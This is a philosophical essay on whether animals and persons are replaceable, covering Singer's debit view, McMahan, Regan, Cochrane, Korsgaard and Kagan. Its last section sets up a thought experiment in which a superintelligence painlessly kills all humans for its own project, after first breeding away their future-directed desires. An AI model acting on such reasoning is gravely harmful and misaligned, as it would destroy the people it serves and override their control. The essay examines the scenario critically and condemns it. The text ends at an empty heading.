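### Hart's challenge and the debit view

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, reviewed the first edition in 1980 and argued that switching from pleasure to preferences does not protect persons. A preference utilitarian wants to maximize the satisfaction of preferences. A person's desires, including the desire to live, can therefore be outweighed by other people's preferences, so Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If someone killed Ann and created Ben, who wanted to live just as much and got what he wanted, there would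 seem to be as much satisfaction as before.

Singer replies that satisfying an existing preference is very different from creating one to satisfy it. Someone's thirst is a reason to give them water, but nobody makes themselves thirsty just because water is plentiful. People do take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but only because they already want the extra pleasure.

He therefore suggests the debit view, which treats an unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger that satisfying the preference merely cancels. Suppose Ann's desire to live has a strength of 10. Her account ends at zero if she lives, but stays at −10 if someone kills her. Creating Ben with an equally strong desire adds another −10, and satisfying his desire brings his account back to zero. However many people like Ben we create, satisfying their preferences can't cancel Ann's debit.

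The debit view would also explain the Asymmetry. A miserable child leaves large debits that nobody can cancel, while a child who gets everything it wants leaves none, so we have a reason not to create the miserable child but no reason to create the satisfied one.

The trouble with the debit view is that nobody gets everything they want, so even a wonderful life ends with a small debit, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Singer imagines a Peopled Universe, whose inhabitants have love, friendship, great art and fulfilling work but die with some desires unsatisfied. On the debit view, a universe with no conscious life would be better. Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, though he admits that a determined preference utilitarian could deny it.

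To explain why it is better, Singer adds things that are good whether or not anyone prefers them, such as pleasure and perhaps love and knowledge. This gives him two kinds of value and no clear rule for when they conflict. In the preface to the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) wrote that the parts of the book about whether a new being can compensate for a killing left him in "the greatest philosophical uncertainty". He was no longer confident that the previous edition had given a satisfactory answer.

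Singer made a further concession that year in his replies on the National Humanities Center's website. The philosopher Leslie Francis had objected that credits can outweigh debits even if they don't cancel them. Singer agreed, saying that his argument ruled out killing someone to create another person with an equally good life, but did not show that it was always wrong to kill someone to create a person with a much better one.

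### Persons are replaceable or having children is wrong

McMahan thinks the debit view, on which satisfying a desire only returns us to zero, fails even before we compare the two kinds of value. It fits desires like thirst, but not categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living and develop only as our minds mature. If the view were true of all desires, then as far as our desires were concerned, the best possible life would be neutral and every real life would be bad.

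We also keep satisfying our old desires, so we need new ones for our lives to stay good. A defender of the debit view could say that new desires are worth having because we already want to go on having a good life. McMahan replies that this assumes that acquiring and satisfying new desires can be part of a good life, which the debit view denies. He adds that people often enjoy working towards a goal, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness. An unsatisfied desire therefore can't be simply a debit.

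Singer's appeal to other values was meant to avoid the conclusion that having children is wrong. McMahan argues that it leads to a dilemma:

1. Every child will have some frustrated preferences, which the debit view counts as bad.
2. Either goods like pleasure and friendship can outweigh frustrated preferences, or no amount of them can.
3. If they can, the good in enough new lives could outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live, so persons are replaceable.
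4. If they can't, nothing can make up for the preferences that a child will have frustrated, so having children is wrong.
5. So either persons are replaceable or having children is wrong.

Singer could try to avoid both results by giving preferences much more weight. Suppose killing Ann counts as a loss of 1,000, while the goods in a new person's life exceed their frustrated preferences by 50. Having a child is then permissible, but killing Ann to create one new person is not. If killing her were the only way to create 21 new people, however, their lives would add 1,050 and the killing would be justified. The extra weight raises the number of new people needed to replace Ann, but it doesn't make her irreplaceable.

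A more promising reply is that a child's friendships make up for the same child's disappointments, whereas killing Ann imposes a loss on one person for the sake of others. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently. But a utilitarian who adds up everybody's gains and losses can't use it, because a simple sum doesn't depend on who gains or loses.

### What Singer holds now

Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended this view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) and replied to their critics in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016).

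This seems to remove his reason for exempting persons. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes the 2014 book as accepting that, for a hedonist, the difference between self-aware beings and others is not important in itself. The book suggests that killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it causes more grief and fear. In the idealised case, nobody grieves or is afraid. Zuolo objects that the theory therefore can't explain why it is wrong to kill people in secret.

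Zuolo also refers readers to *Singer on Killing Animals*, a chapter by the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, which describes how ambiguous the third edition of *Practical Ethics* already was because it argued partly from preferences and partly from pleasure. The ambiguity matters because the two kinds of argument give persons very different protection. If a new hen's pleasure can make up for the pleasure lost when another hen is killed, the same is true of persons, and only the argument from preferences could rule out replacing them.

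Delon concludes that Singer lost his case that persons are irreplaceable when he changed his theory. McMahan thinks Singer never had a successful case. In McMahan's view, whether persons are replaceable depends on whether a utilitarian counts the well-being of individuals who will exist only as a result of the choice, not on whether well-being consists of pleasure or satisfied preferences. He describes the 2014 book's discussion of replaceability as brief and inconclusive.

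In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), the latest version of his 1975 book, Singer also says he is still in doubt about whether it is good to create farm animals that will have happy lives, and whether this could justify killing them. His position is therefore more hesitant than the one implied by the theory he now accepts. Total hedonistic utilitarianism permits killing one hen and replacing it with another, and would in principle permit the same with people.

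### McMahan's more limited replaceability

McMahan thinks Singer was right that some individuals are replaceable and persons are not, but he defends a weaker version of the claim on different grounds. Like Singer, he starts with pregnancy, where many people think that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of poor quality, the woman has a moral reason to have an abortion and conceive another child. He argues that if this holds late in pregnancy, it should also hold for a premature baby that is younger and less developed than the fetus.

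His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An individual that is not self-conscious has only a very weak interest in continuing to live, because it has only weak links with its own future.
2. There is a moral reason to create an individual who will have a good life.
3. The reason to give an existing individual a benefit it has an interest in is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone.
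4. But when the existing individual's interest is very weak and both cannot live, the reason to create a better-off individual can outweigh it.
5. So some animals, fetuses and newborn babies are in principle replaceable.

The step about creating good lives goes further than the strict Asymmetry he used in his earlier work, though it fits the Weak Asymmetry he preferred. For convenience, he calls the reason to create a good life "impersonal", because it doesn't come from the interests of anyone who already exists.

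The outweighing step in McMahan's argument requires the new individual to be better off. The farmer's new hen is only as well off as the old one, so it isn't clear that the argument permits the exchange. That depends on whether the old hen's remaining years have impersonal value in addition to her own interest in them. It seems that they should, because if there are impersonal reasons to produce a new hen's good years, there should be the same reasons to preserve an existing hen's.

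Suppose each hen would have seven good years, impersonal value is weighted at one tenth, and the old hen's interest in her future is about 0.43 after the earlier discount for chickens.

| What the farmer does | First hen's interest | Impersonal value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first hen | 0.43 | 0.7 | 1.13 |
| Replaces her with an equally happy hen | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Replaces her with a hen whose life is twice as good | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

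On these figures, the equal exchange is wrong, because the impersonal values are equal and the old hen's interest counts in favour of keeping her. The new hen's life would have to be about 60 per cent better to justify the killing. If the old hen's future had no impersonal value, an equally happy hen would be enough, since 0.7 is more than 0.43. But it would be odd to give impersonal value to the good years of a possible hen and not to the same years of an actual hen.

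This also affects the case for benign carnivorism. If the new hen's life makes up only for the impersonal value the farmer destroys, the pleasure of eating the old hen must still justify overriding her interest. Four slightly better meals fell far short of that, even after a steep discount. Replacement would therefore do much less to justify the killing than it first seems, unless the new hen's life were considerably better.

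Persons have much stronger links with their futures, and usually more good in those futures. McMahan thinks their interest in living will almost always outweigh the reason to create one better-off person. But he sees that large numbers are a problem for his own view too. An adult human who would have had 17 more good years loses about 15.5 units after discounting. Counting the impersonal value of those years at a tenth adds 1.7 units, for a total of 17.2. Each new person with 17 good years would also add 1.7 units, so eleven of them would outweigh the person killed.

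His solution is to give up utilitarianism and accept constraints on action, in particular a constraint against killing individuals who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. This constraint can forbid a killing even when the killing would have the best results. He doesn't think any constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions, but he expects it never will be in practice.

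The strength of the constraint varies with the victim's moral status, which in McMahan's view depends on psychological capacities. The constraint protects persons strongly but hens only weakly. McMahan can therefore hold that an animal matters for its own sake and has an interest in living, but is still replaceable.

The constraint is the main thing that protects persons from being outweighed by large numbers, so it matters a great deal why it should be strong for them and weak for others. A healthy newborn baby has few links with its future and, on McMahan's account, a low moral status, so it too is replaceable in principle by a better-off child if only one of them can live. Many people will want a constraint that fully protects the baby. They then face the old difficulty of explaining why it protects all babies and no hens, even though some hens may have more developed minds than some babies.

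### Whether hatching a hen benefits it

Tatjana Višak thinks utilitarians can avoid these problems by refusing to count new lives as compensation at all. Višak (2016), in *Do utilitarians need to accept the replaceability argument?*, argues that utilitarianism doesn't commit them to it. The central reasoning, which Delon sets out in his survey, runs roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarians should aim to make individuals better off.
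2. An individual is better off in one outcome than in another only if it has some level of well-being in both.
3. A hen that never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero.
4. So hatching a hen does not make it better off.
5. Killing a contented hen makes her worse off than she would have been.
6. So hatching one hen cannot compensate for killing another.

Killing a hen lowers her lifetime well-being, even though she has no well-being once she is dead. A hen that never hatches also has no well-being, but she has no lifetime total to compare.

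Hare thought people compare existence with non-existence all the time. Happy people are glad they exist, and he said he would rather live as a trout on a small English fish farm than not exist. Višak's side can accept that existing individuals are glad to be alive without concluding that anyone would have missed out if they had never existed.

Nils Holtug criticises Višak's position in *The Value of Coming into Existence*, a chapter in the same book as hers. He holds that existing can be better for an individual than never existing. We can start with a hen that exists and compare the good in her life with the absence of any good or bad for her if she had never hatched. If her life is good for her, it is natural to say that it is better for her than never existing. This comparison does not require Holtug to believe that there are unhatched hens who are badly off.

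Resolving the dispute about the word "better" may not settle much. Višak could grant that a contented hen's life is good for her and still deny that we have a reason to create hens so that they can enjoy such lives. A hen who is never hatched has no complaint, and we could not complain on anyone else's behalf.

Višak's position is harder to defend when the life would be bad, as with the couple whose child would suffer. Suppose the farmer could hatch a chick with a genetic defect that would leave it in constant agony. If coming into existence can't make anyone better off, it can't make anyone worse off either. She could say that once the chick exists, the farmer must relieve its pain or kill it painlessly, but most people think he should not have hatched it. To agree with them, she needs a defence of the Asymmetry.

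Holtug can explain the case more easily, because on his view existence can be worse for the chick than never existing. But even if he is right that hatching a contented replacement benefits her, that does not by itself give the farmer a reason to kill the existing hen. The farmer also has to show that a benefit to one animal can make up for a loss to another. Total utilitarians assume that it can, but most people would immediately reject this assumption if someone applied it to them.

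## A chimpanzee killed to save two children: whether animals have a right to life

McMahan uses an organ transplant case to compare people's views on killing animals and killing people to save others. Two five-year-old children will die without new organs, and doctors could save both by painlessly killing a chimpanzee and transplanting its organs. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill a third five-year-old for organs, but most people think doctors may kill the chimpanzee. McMahan expects most people who have given up meat for moral reasons to think so too.

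His inference from the case is short:

1. If a chimpanzee had the same right not to be killed as a person, killing it to save two children would be wrong, just as killing a third child would be.
2. Killing the chimpanzee would not be wrong.
3. So chimpanzees do not have the same right as persons, and other animals presumably don't either.

The argument depends on the second step. McMahan himself says that people's intuitions about the moral status of animals are "contaminated by self-interest and irrational religious belief" and almost wholly unreliable. He trusts this intuition more, partly because vegetarians share it and partly because he thinks chimpanzees and normal five-year-olds differ in ways that matter. The vegetarians' agreement is only modest evidence, since someone can give up meat and still care far more about children than about apes.

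Loyalty to our own species probably can't justify the killing, though. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child for its organs. If doctors may kill the chimpanzee, it must have weaker protection against being killed than a child has.

### Whether a weaker right is still a right

McMahan (2000), in *Animals*, gives separate explanations of why it is wrong to kill persons and animals. Persons can decide how their own lives should go, so each has authority over their own life, and killing them against their will overrides that authority. All persons have this authority equally, so McMahan thinks killing one is as wrong as killing another. An animal that can't plan its life has no such authority. Killing it is objectionable only to the extent that the animal loses a good future, so killing a dog is worse than killing a frog.

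On this view, rights don't protect a contented animal that someone wants to eat, so we have to weigh interests, and the result depends heavily on how we weigh them. In 2000 McMahan thought that benign carnivorism could in principle be permissible, because the animals would fare at least as well as under any alternative that people could reasonably be required to provide. By 2008 he thought that the animal's interest outweighs the diners'.

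McMahan doubts that it makes sense to compromise by giving animals a weaker right to life, one that gives way to the lives of two children but not to the taste of meat. People generally think that a right of a given type is equally strong in everyone who has it. He argues that if a right's strength varied with the interest it protects, a theory of rights would hardly differ from a theory based on respect for interests.

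But the two theories would differ if a right required the benefits of killing to exceed the harm by a wide margin. Suppose a chimpanzee would lose 10 units by dying and each child would lose 60. Suppose too that the chimpanzee's right allows people to kill it only if others gain more than three times what it loses. They may then kill it to save two children, who gain 120 between them, but not to save two other chimpanzees, who gain only 20. If we only had to weigh interests, both killings would be permissible.

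In 2000 McMahan accepted this last result, writing that no constraint seems to forbid sacrificing an animal for the greater good of others, "whether human or animal". But many people would surely be shocked if a vet killed a healthy stray dog to transplant its organs into two other dogs. If they are right, the stray has some protection beyond the weight of its interests. McMahan's later work on replaceability includes a constraint on killing that is strong for persons and weak for hens, which is very close to the weaker right he once dismissed.

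### Regan and the lifeboat

Tom Regan, an American philosopher, thought that animals and people have the same right to respect. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay based on his book of the same name, says of modern farming that "what is wrong isn't the pain, isn't the suffering, isn't the deprivation." These make it worse, but the fundamental wrong is to treat animals as resources. His argument runs roughly as follows:

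1. People have inherent value, which doesn't depend on their usefulness to anyone else.
2. This value can't depend on intelligence, reason or autonomy, because some human beings lack these and still have it in full.
3. What these human beings share with everyone else is that each is the subject of a life, a conscious individual whose life can go well or badly for it.
4. The animals that people commonly eat are also subjects of a life.
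5. So they have inherent value too, and they have it equally.

Regan supports the first step with the case of his rich, cranky Aunt Bea. If he killed her secretly, he could give much of her money to a children's hospital and produce far more happiness than she will ever have. He thinks a utilitarian would have to approve. He says that to explain why killing her is wrong, we must value her and not just the pleasure and pain in her life.

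Regan uses "subjects of a life" to mean individuals that "want and prefer things, believe and feel things, recall and expect things". Pigs and cows probably qualify. Hens are less certain because experiments have found little foresight in them, though Regan is confident that the animals people routinely eat do qualify. He thinks the fundamental wrong is treating such animals as resources, and good living conditions don't change that. A farmer who gives a cow three happy years and then sells her as beef still treats her as a resource, so Regan calls for an end to commercial animal farming. By the same reasoning, doctors may not kill the chimpanzee for its organs, just as Regan may not kill his aunt for her money.

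One of Regan's own cases seems to conflict with this. Four normal adults and a dog are in a lifeboat, and all of them will die unless one goes overboard. Regan thinks it would not be wrong to throw out the dog. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1985), he explains that nobody has a right to have their lesser harm count for more than someone else's greater harm, and he assumes the dog would lose less by dying. He compares individuals one at a time and doesn't add up their losses, so numbers make no difference. By his reasoning, it would be permissible to throw out a million dogs to save the four people, or a million people to save one dog if death would harm each of them less than it would harm the dog.

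Individuals can therefore have equal value without having equally valuable futures. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas*, similarly distinguishes treating individuals equally from holding that their lives are equally valuable.

Regan says the lifeboat case doesn't justify experiments on animals, because the dog is already in as much danger as the people, while researchers force danger onto animals that would otherwise be safe. The healthy chimpanzee is like the laboratory animal, because only the children are dying, and killing the chimpanzee would transfer their danger to an individual that was not at risk.

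Singer replied in the same exchange with the case of a virus that is killing both dogs and people. Scientists can find a cure only through fatal experiments on some of those infected. Nobody has forced the dogs into danger, so Singer argued that Regan should let the scientists use a dog. Since numbers don't count in Regan's view, he should also prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one person. Singer pointed out that a utilitarian would stop long before that, because the dogs' losses would eventually add up to more than the person's.

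This is a serious problem for Regan. If the chimpanzee had the same fatal disease as the children but its organs were still healthy, his principle would seem to allow doctors to kill it, and to kill any number of other infected chimpanzees to save one child. The principle also has an awkward result for people. If there were no dog in the boat and one of the four adults were a ninety-year-old man, the others could apparently throw him out without drawing lots, because he would lose least.

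### Cochrane's right to life without a right to freedom

Alasdair Cochrane, a British political theorist, thinks animals can have a right to life even though they have less to lose than people. In *Animal rights and animal experiments* (2007), he uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, under which an individual has a right if some part of its well-being is a sufficient reason to place other people under a duty. The interest behind the right can be weaker than a typical person's, as long as it is strong enough to justify the duty.

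Cochrane largely accepts McMahan's account of how strong interests are. He thinks an animal has a weak interest in staying alive because it doesn't enjoy thinking about its future, has no long-term projects and has only weak psychological links with its later self. But the same is true of a baby or a person with severe cognitive impairments. If the interest is too weak to forbid killing an animal in research that may save lives, it is also too weak to forbid killing these human beings. Cochrane finds this too horrific to accept, so he concludes that the interest is strong enough to forbid the killing in both cases.

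One might reply that a baby has a richer life ahead of it than a dog. Cochrane answers that some people with severe impairments will never have a richer life than a dog's. He also argues that, although poetry and friendship may be better than walks and food, the dog's life matters as much to the dog as the poet's does to the poet. This second claim is harder to accept because it makes it hard to explain how one individual could have more at stake than another, yet Cochrane himself thinks continued life is worth more to most people than to animals.

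On Cochrane's view, killing a contented animal for food violates its right to life, since the pleasure of a meal is a much weaker reason than medical progress. Killing the chimpanzee for its organs is also wrong, because doing so closely resembles a fatal experiment meant to save lives. But Cochrane accepts elsewhere that people who would otherwise starve may hunt a whale. The whale is no more to blame for their hunger than the chimpanzee is for the children's illness, so he needs to explain why saving human lives can override the whale's right to life but not the chimpanzee's.

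Cochrane differs from Regan about captivity. According to the summary of his book *Animal rights without liberation*, most sentient animals are not autonomous and so have no intrinsic interest in liberty. He would therefore allow experiments that cause no pain and do not kill the animal. To be consistent, he would also allow such experiments on babies, provided they do the babies no harm and the families don't object. He leaves open whether great apes are autonomous. If they are, the chimpanzee might have a right to freedom as well.

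### Korsgaard on animals as ends in themselves

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard bases her defence of animals on the ethics of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, though he would have rejected her defence. Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means to our own ends. He thought we could use animals as mere means because they are not rational and cannot join us in making moral laws.

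In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, Korsgaard argues that Kant overlooked part of what people claim for themselves. When a woman looks for shelter in a storm, she treats staying warm and dry as worth pursuing and expects others not to interfere. She makes this claim partly because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad. A cow is such a creature too, so the woman cannot consistently deny that the cow's good also gives the cow a claim on others.

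Korsgaard also thinks everything good must be good for someone. In *Interacting with Animals* (2011), she imagines taking some pleasure away from Jack to give Jill a greater one. This is good for Jill and bad for Jack, and the combined result is not better for anyone. We therefore can't justify killing the chimpanzee by subtracting its loss from the two children's gains.

In her essay on medical research she goes further, saying that we may not sacrifice an animal's good simply because this promotes the good of another creature. That seems to rule out taking the chimpanzee's organs. But in 2011 she was more cautious. She thought we might choose to feed a starving person before a starving animal, because the person may have more to lose. She treated killing an animal to save a starving person as a separate question, and did not rule it out. She said only that if we may do it, the reason can't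 simply be that it does the most good.

She is clearer about food. Animals can't consent to what we do to them, so she asks what they would plausibly agree to if they could. Keeping sheep for wool or hens for eggs might pass this test if the animals live well, but no animal would plausibly agree to an early death so that someone could eat it.

Korsgaard's view also affects the claim that the chimpanzee has less to lose. In his 2019 review of her book *Fellow Creatures* in The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel quotes her reply that even if a rabbit's life is less important to the rabbit than yours is to you, it contains everything that can ever be good for the rabbit, except perhaps the lives of her offspring. This is a good reason not to dismiss the rabbit's death, but it doesn't show that the rabbit loses as much as you would, since someone who loses all of a small fortune can still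 lose less than someone who loses all of a large one.

Korsgaard calls it "simply inconsistent" to protect people from being sacrificed while deciding whether to sacrifice animals by weighing costs and benefits. McMahan does treat people and animals differently in this way, because he thinks only persons have authority over their own lives. They disagree about what protects a being from being sacrificed. If having a life that can go well or badly is enough, the chimpanzee is protected. But if protection requires the ability to direct one's own life, newborn babies lack it and the chimpanzee may too.

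### Sentience as sufficient

Charlton and Francione require even less of an animal than Regan does. In their essay on Big Think, they argue that any sentient being has an interest in staying alive, because sentience evolved to help animals survive. They write that denying that death harms such a being would be like denying that blindness harms a being with eyes. They also point out that trapped animals will chew off their own limbs to escape.

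The evolutionary argument is weak. The capacity to become pregnant evolved because it produced children, but it doesn't follow that every woman has an interest in having them. A trapped animal may also be trying to escape pain or fear rather than death. The comparison with amnesia is more persuasive. Like Harman's woman who lives in the moment, some people with amnesia have no thoughts about the future. But they are still aware of themselves at each moment, and ending that awareness would harm them.

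For Charlton and Francione, killing a contented animal for food is therefore wrong however humane the method. They don't discuss transplants, but The Philosopher's *Animals Property and Personhood* sets out a view of Francione's that applies to them. It describes animal welfare law as treating animals as "quasi-persons", whose interest in humane treatment counts but whose interest in not being used and killed does not. Francione regards this second interest as the main mark of a person. He uses "person" for a moral standing that every sentient being should have, not for self-conscious and rational individuals. If the chimpanzee has that standing, his view clearly implies that doctors may not use it as a source of organs.

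The same would be true of a pig, which matters in practice because surgeons have begun transplanting kidneys from genetically modified pigs into people. Many people who would hesitate to kill the chimpanzee would not hesitate to kill the pig. Charlton and Francione could say that this shows prejudice, but even if death harms the pig, it doesn't follow that we may never kill it to save a dying patient. To show that, they also need an argument against sacrificing one individual for another, like Regan's or Korsgaard's.

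### A threshold or a scale

These theories disagree about where moral status begins and whether it comes in degrees. One possibility is that everyone above a threshold has the same status. Regan puts the threshold at being the subject of a life, and Cochrane puts it at sentience. McMahan puts it at being a person, but thinks that animals below it have different degrees of protection. Another possibility is that status keeps rising with mental capacity, without limit. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference.

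| Individual | Threshold at sentience | Threshold at personhood, scale below | Scale without a top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical adult human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult with exceptional mental capacities | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Cochrane, in *In Defence of Sentient Rights* (2025), answers the objection that sentience comes in degrees, like the light from a lamp with a dimmer switch, by replying that "a dimmer switch is still either off or on." A gorilla may have a stronger interest in living than a goldfish, but each has a stake in its own life, so each has a right to equal consideration of its interests. This explains how moral status could have a threshold at sentience, but it doesn't rule out that differences in sentience above the threshold also matter.

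The threshold at personhood has a similar problem. Self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy all come in degrees, so it is odd for differences in them to matter greatly below the line and not at all above it. McMahan can say that what matters is authority over one's own life, which an individual either has or lacks. But then a tiny difference in mental capacity could decide whether an individual has a person's full protection or only has its interests weighed against those of others.

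In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that people count more than animals, and some animals more than others, because the mental capacities that give an individual its moral status come in degrees. He argues that animals also have rights against being harmed, but weaker ones than people have. On this view, the chimpanzee can have a right to life even though saving two children overrides it. A contented hen's right is weaker still, but it could be strong enough to forbid killing her for a slightly better dinner.

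The obvious problem is that some people would count for more than others. Kagan suggests using a few broad levels in practice, because nobody could measure each individual's status precisely. Ordinary adults would then share a level. But this makes their equality a useful simplification, whereas most people think it is a basic moral fact. Any being with much greater capacities than humans could also rank above them on this scale.

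### Humans with the capacities of an animal

Suppose the potential donor is instead an orphaned child, born with cognitive impairments so severe that her mental capacities will never exceed a chimpanzee's. Almost nobody would let doctors kill her to save the other two children. This judgment is hard to reconcile with believing both that doctors may kill the chimpanzee and that moral status depends on mental capacities. Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases, an unfortunate name because it describes real people as marginal.

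Babies and people with dementia are slightly easier cases, because babies will probably become persons and most people with dementia once were. The orphan has never been a person and never will be. Regan and Cochrane respond by raising the protection of animals to match hers, while McMahan partly lowers hers. He thinks people should treat animals much better than they do, but that killing a human being like the orphan is wrong for the same basic reasons as killing an animal with similar capacities. He thinks everyone else usually also has strong reasons to protect such a child because her parents love her, but the orphan has no such parents.

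He uses orphans like her to test whether researchers are being impartial. If they would refuse to experiment on such a child but would use an animal with equal or greater mental capacities, they owe us an explanation of the difference.

Many people would answer that the child is human. McMahan tests this with imaginary animals that combine human and chimpanzee genes. One has 99.9 per cent human genes, but the genes that build its brain come from a chimpanzee, so it has a chimpanzee's mind. Another has 99.9 per cent chimpanzee genes and a human mind. If genes determine species and species determines moral status, the first should have the higher status. It is very hard to believe that the second, which might be able to ask us not to kill it, has the lower status.

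McMahan argues that if the child's humanity mattered only to other humans, much as a family relationship matters only to relatives, Martians would be free to treat her as we treat animals. But most people think that Martians would wrong her by killing her for food. If they are right, something about the child herself must explain why, and a chimpanzee with the same capacities may have it too.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, objects to the argument's sorting of individuals by their present abilities. She holds that a baby is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of creature. An adult who has lost the ability to reason is still a human being who should be able to reason, and so differs from an animal that was never meant to. Korsgaard does not use this to deny moral standing to animals. A defender of eating meat might try, but would have to explain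 why an ability that an individual should have had, but never will have, gives it a stronger claim to life. The missing ability may give others a reason to help the child, as they would help someone who had lost their sight, but that is not yet a reason to protect her life more strongly than the chimpanzee's.

Kagan answers that it can matter what someone could have been. The orphan could have been a person if her brain had developed normally, and he thinks this may give her a somewhat higher status than an animal with the same abilities. Cochrane reports a related, earlier argument by the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock that we can imagine having been born with a severe impairment but not having been born a monkey. Cochrane finds both equally far-fetched.

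Kagan's version doesn't depend on what we can imagine about ourselves, but a modest rise in status would not give the orphan the same protection as other children, and most people believe she has that protection. His version also depends on which possibilities count. If scientists discovered a cheap treatment that made chimpanzee embryos grow up to be persons, every chimpanzee born afterwards without it could have been a person too.

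## Well-treated humans painlessly killed by a superintelligence

If moral status keeps rising with mental capacity, a superintelligence could outrank humans. A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose one has looked after humanity for several generations. People are healthy and safe, live among family and friends, and have plenty to do that they enjoy. Then one night the superintelligence kills every human at the same instant, without warning or pain, to use their land and energy for a project of its own. If it had spared them, they would have gone on living well.

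This case is the human counterpart of shooting a free-range pig in its sleep. Nobody is afraid beforehand, and nobody is left to grieve because everyone dies together. The question is whether the killing wrongs these people, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

### Whether the killer can wrong anyone

Only a moral agent, an individual that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, has duties to others, so a bear that kills a hiker doesn't wrong him. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. A system might predict exactly how people would object to its plans, and allow for their objections, without treating them as a reason to stop.

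If the superintelligence is like this, it does not wrong the people it kills, just as an earthquake does not, though their deaths may be terrible for them. Its makers may have wronged them, much as a zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open wrongs the visitors. Their having died before most of the victims were born would not excuse them, since someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer under a school wrongs the children it kills.

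There is some reason to think an advanced AI could be a moral agent. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes current AI systems as apparently able to be reasonable and rational in the American philosopher John Rawls's sense of these words. Roughly, a rational agent can pursue an idea of what is good for it, and a reasonable one can keep to fair terms with others. The paper uses this to argue about what people owe to AI systems, but a system that can keep to fair terms can also wrong people by breaking them.

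Being a moral agent may not require consciousness. Suppose the superintelligence can follow moral reasons but feels nothing. On the common view that things can be good or bad only for a conscious individual, it would have no interests to weigh against those of the humans it kills. Killing them would then be harder to defend than slaughtering animals, which at least gives people the pleasure of eating meat. A conscious superintelligence would have a better defence, so the rest of the discussion assumes that the superintelligence is a conscious moral agent.

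### What the victims lose

On the Epicurean view, the victims lose nothing. Epicureans can usually object to murder because of the fear and grief it causes. Even a secret murder leaves friends wondering where the victim has gone, but this killing causes no fear or grief. Burkhardt's argument from uncertainty still gives the superintelligence a reason to spare people, unless it has somehow proved that death is harmless. An Epicurean who wants to condemn the killing would then have to say that it wrongs people without harming them, perhaps by overriding their authority over their own lives.

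On the deprivation account, the killing does enormous harm. If each good year contains one unit of well-being, a woman with forty good years ahead of her loses forty units, or two hundred if the superintelligence's medicine would have kept her well for two hundred years. Better care therefore makes the killing more harmful. The same is true on a farm, where a healthy, contented animal has more to lose than a sick one.

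The people in this case depend on the superintelligence as completely as Annie the cow depended on her farmer. It might therefore argue in its defense that if it had spared them tonight, it would have killed them next week anyway. This defense works no better than the farmer's did, because the superintelligence could abandon its plan.

### What else extinction would destroy

The killing also ends the human species. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has asked why extinction caused by a superintelligence would be bad, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by what they add to this.

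- On equivalence views, there is nothing to add. Extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so it would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children.
- On further-loss views, the absence of humans is bad as well, because of all the happy people who will never live, for example, or the science and art that nobody will finish.
- On pro-extinctionist views, a world without humans would be better, because human suffering and the damage people do to other species would end. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing. Benatar accepts extinction only if it comes about through people ceasing to have children.

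Torres also considers an extinction that is instant, painless and without warning. On an equivalence view, whether this would be bad depends on whether Epicurus was right that death does not harm the person who dies. If he was right, nothing bad would have happened, but if he was wrong, the deaths of more than eight billion people would be very bad, even though nobody suffered. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks extinction would usually cause a special kind of suffering, because the last people would despair at knowing that everything was ending, but people killed without warning would not feel this despair.

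Further-loss theorists can condemn the killing even if they agree with Epicurus. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years. But people who never exist have no complaint, so their absence may make extinction much worse without showing that it wrongs anyone. Some further losses do belong to the victims, since many people want their children or their life's work to outlast them. Carruthers used his example of Astrid and the statue to ask whether frustrating such a wish harms someone who never learns of it.

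Some writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include intelligent machines that descend from us. On such a definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, but each victim would lose just as much as under a narrower definition.

### People without plans

Most adults want to see their children grow up, finish what they have started or simply be alive next summer. Desire-based accounts therefore count death as bad for them. Adults also satisfy Cigman's strict version, which requires understanding what death would take away.

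But a superintelligence could change what people want. In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves who would be contented with their lots". He also wonders whether people did this to animals by domesticating them. Suppose the superintelligence has gently bred and educated people over several generations until they enjoy every day and never think about the future, like the happy woman in Harman's example.

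If death is bad only for those who have a reason of their own to want more life, killing this last generation harms nobody. The superintelligence would have made the killing harmless by first breeding out the desires that made it harmful. It is hard to believe that this could work, however content the people are. On the deprivation account, killing them still harms them, because they would have enjoyed the next day whether or not they ever thought about it.

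### Why a cleverer killer does not shrink the loss

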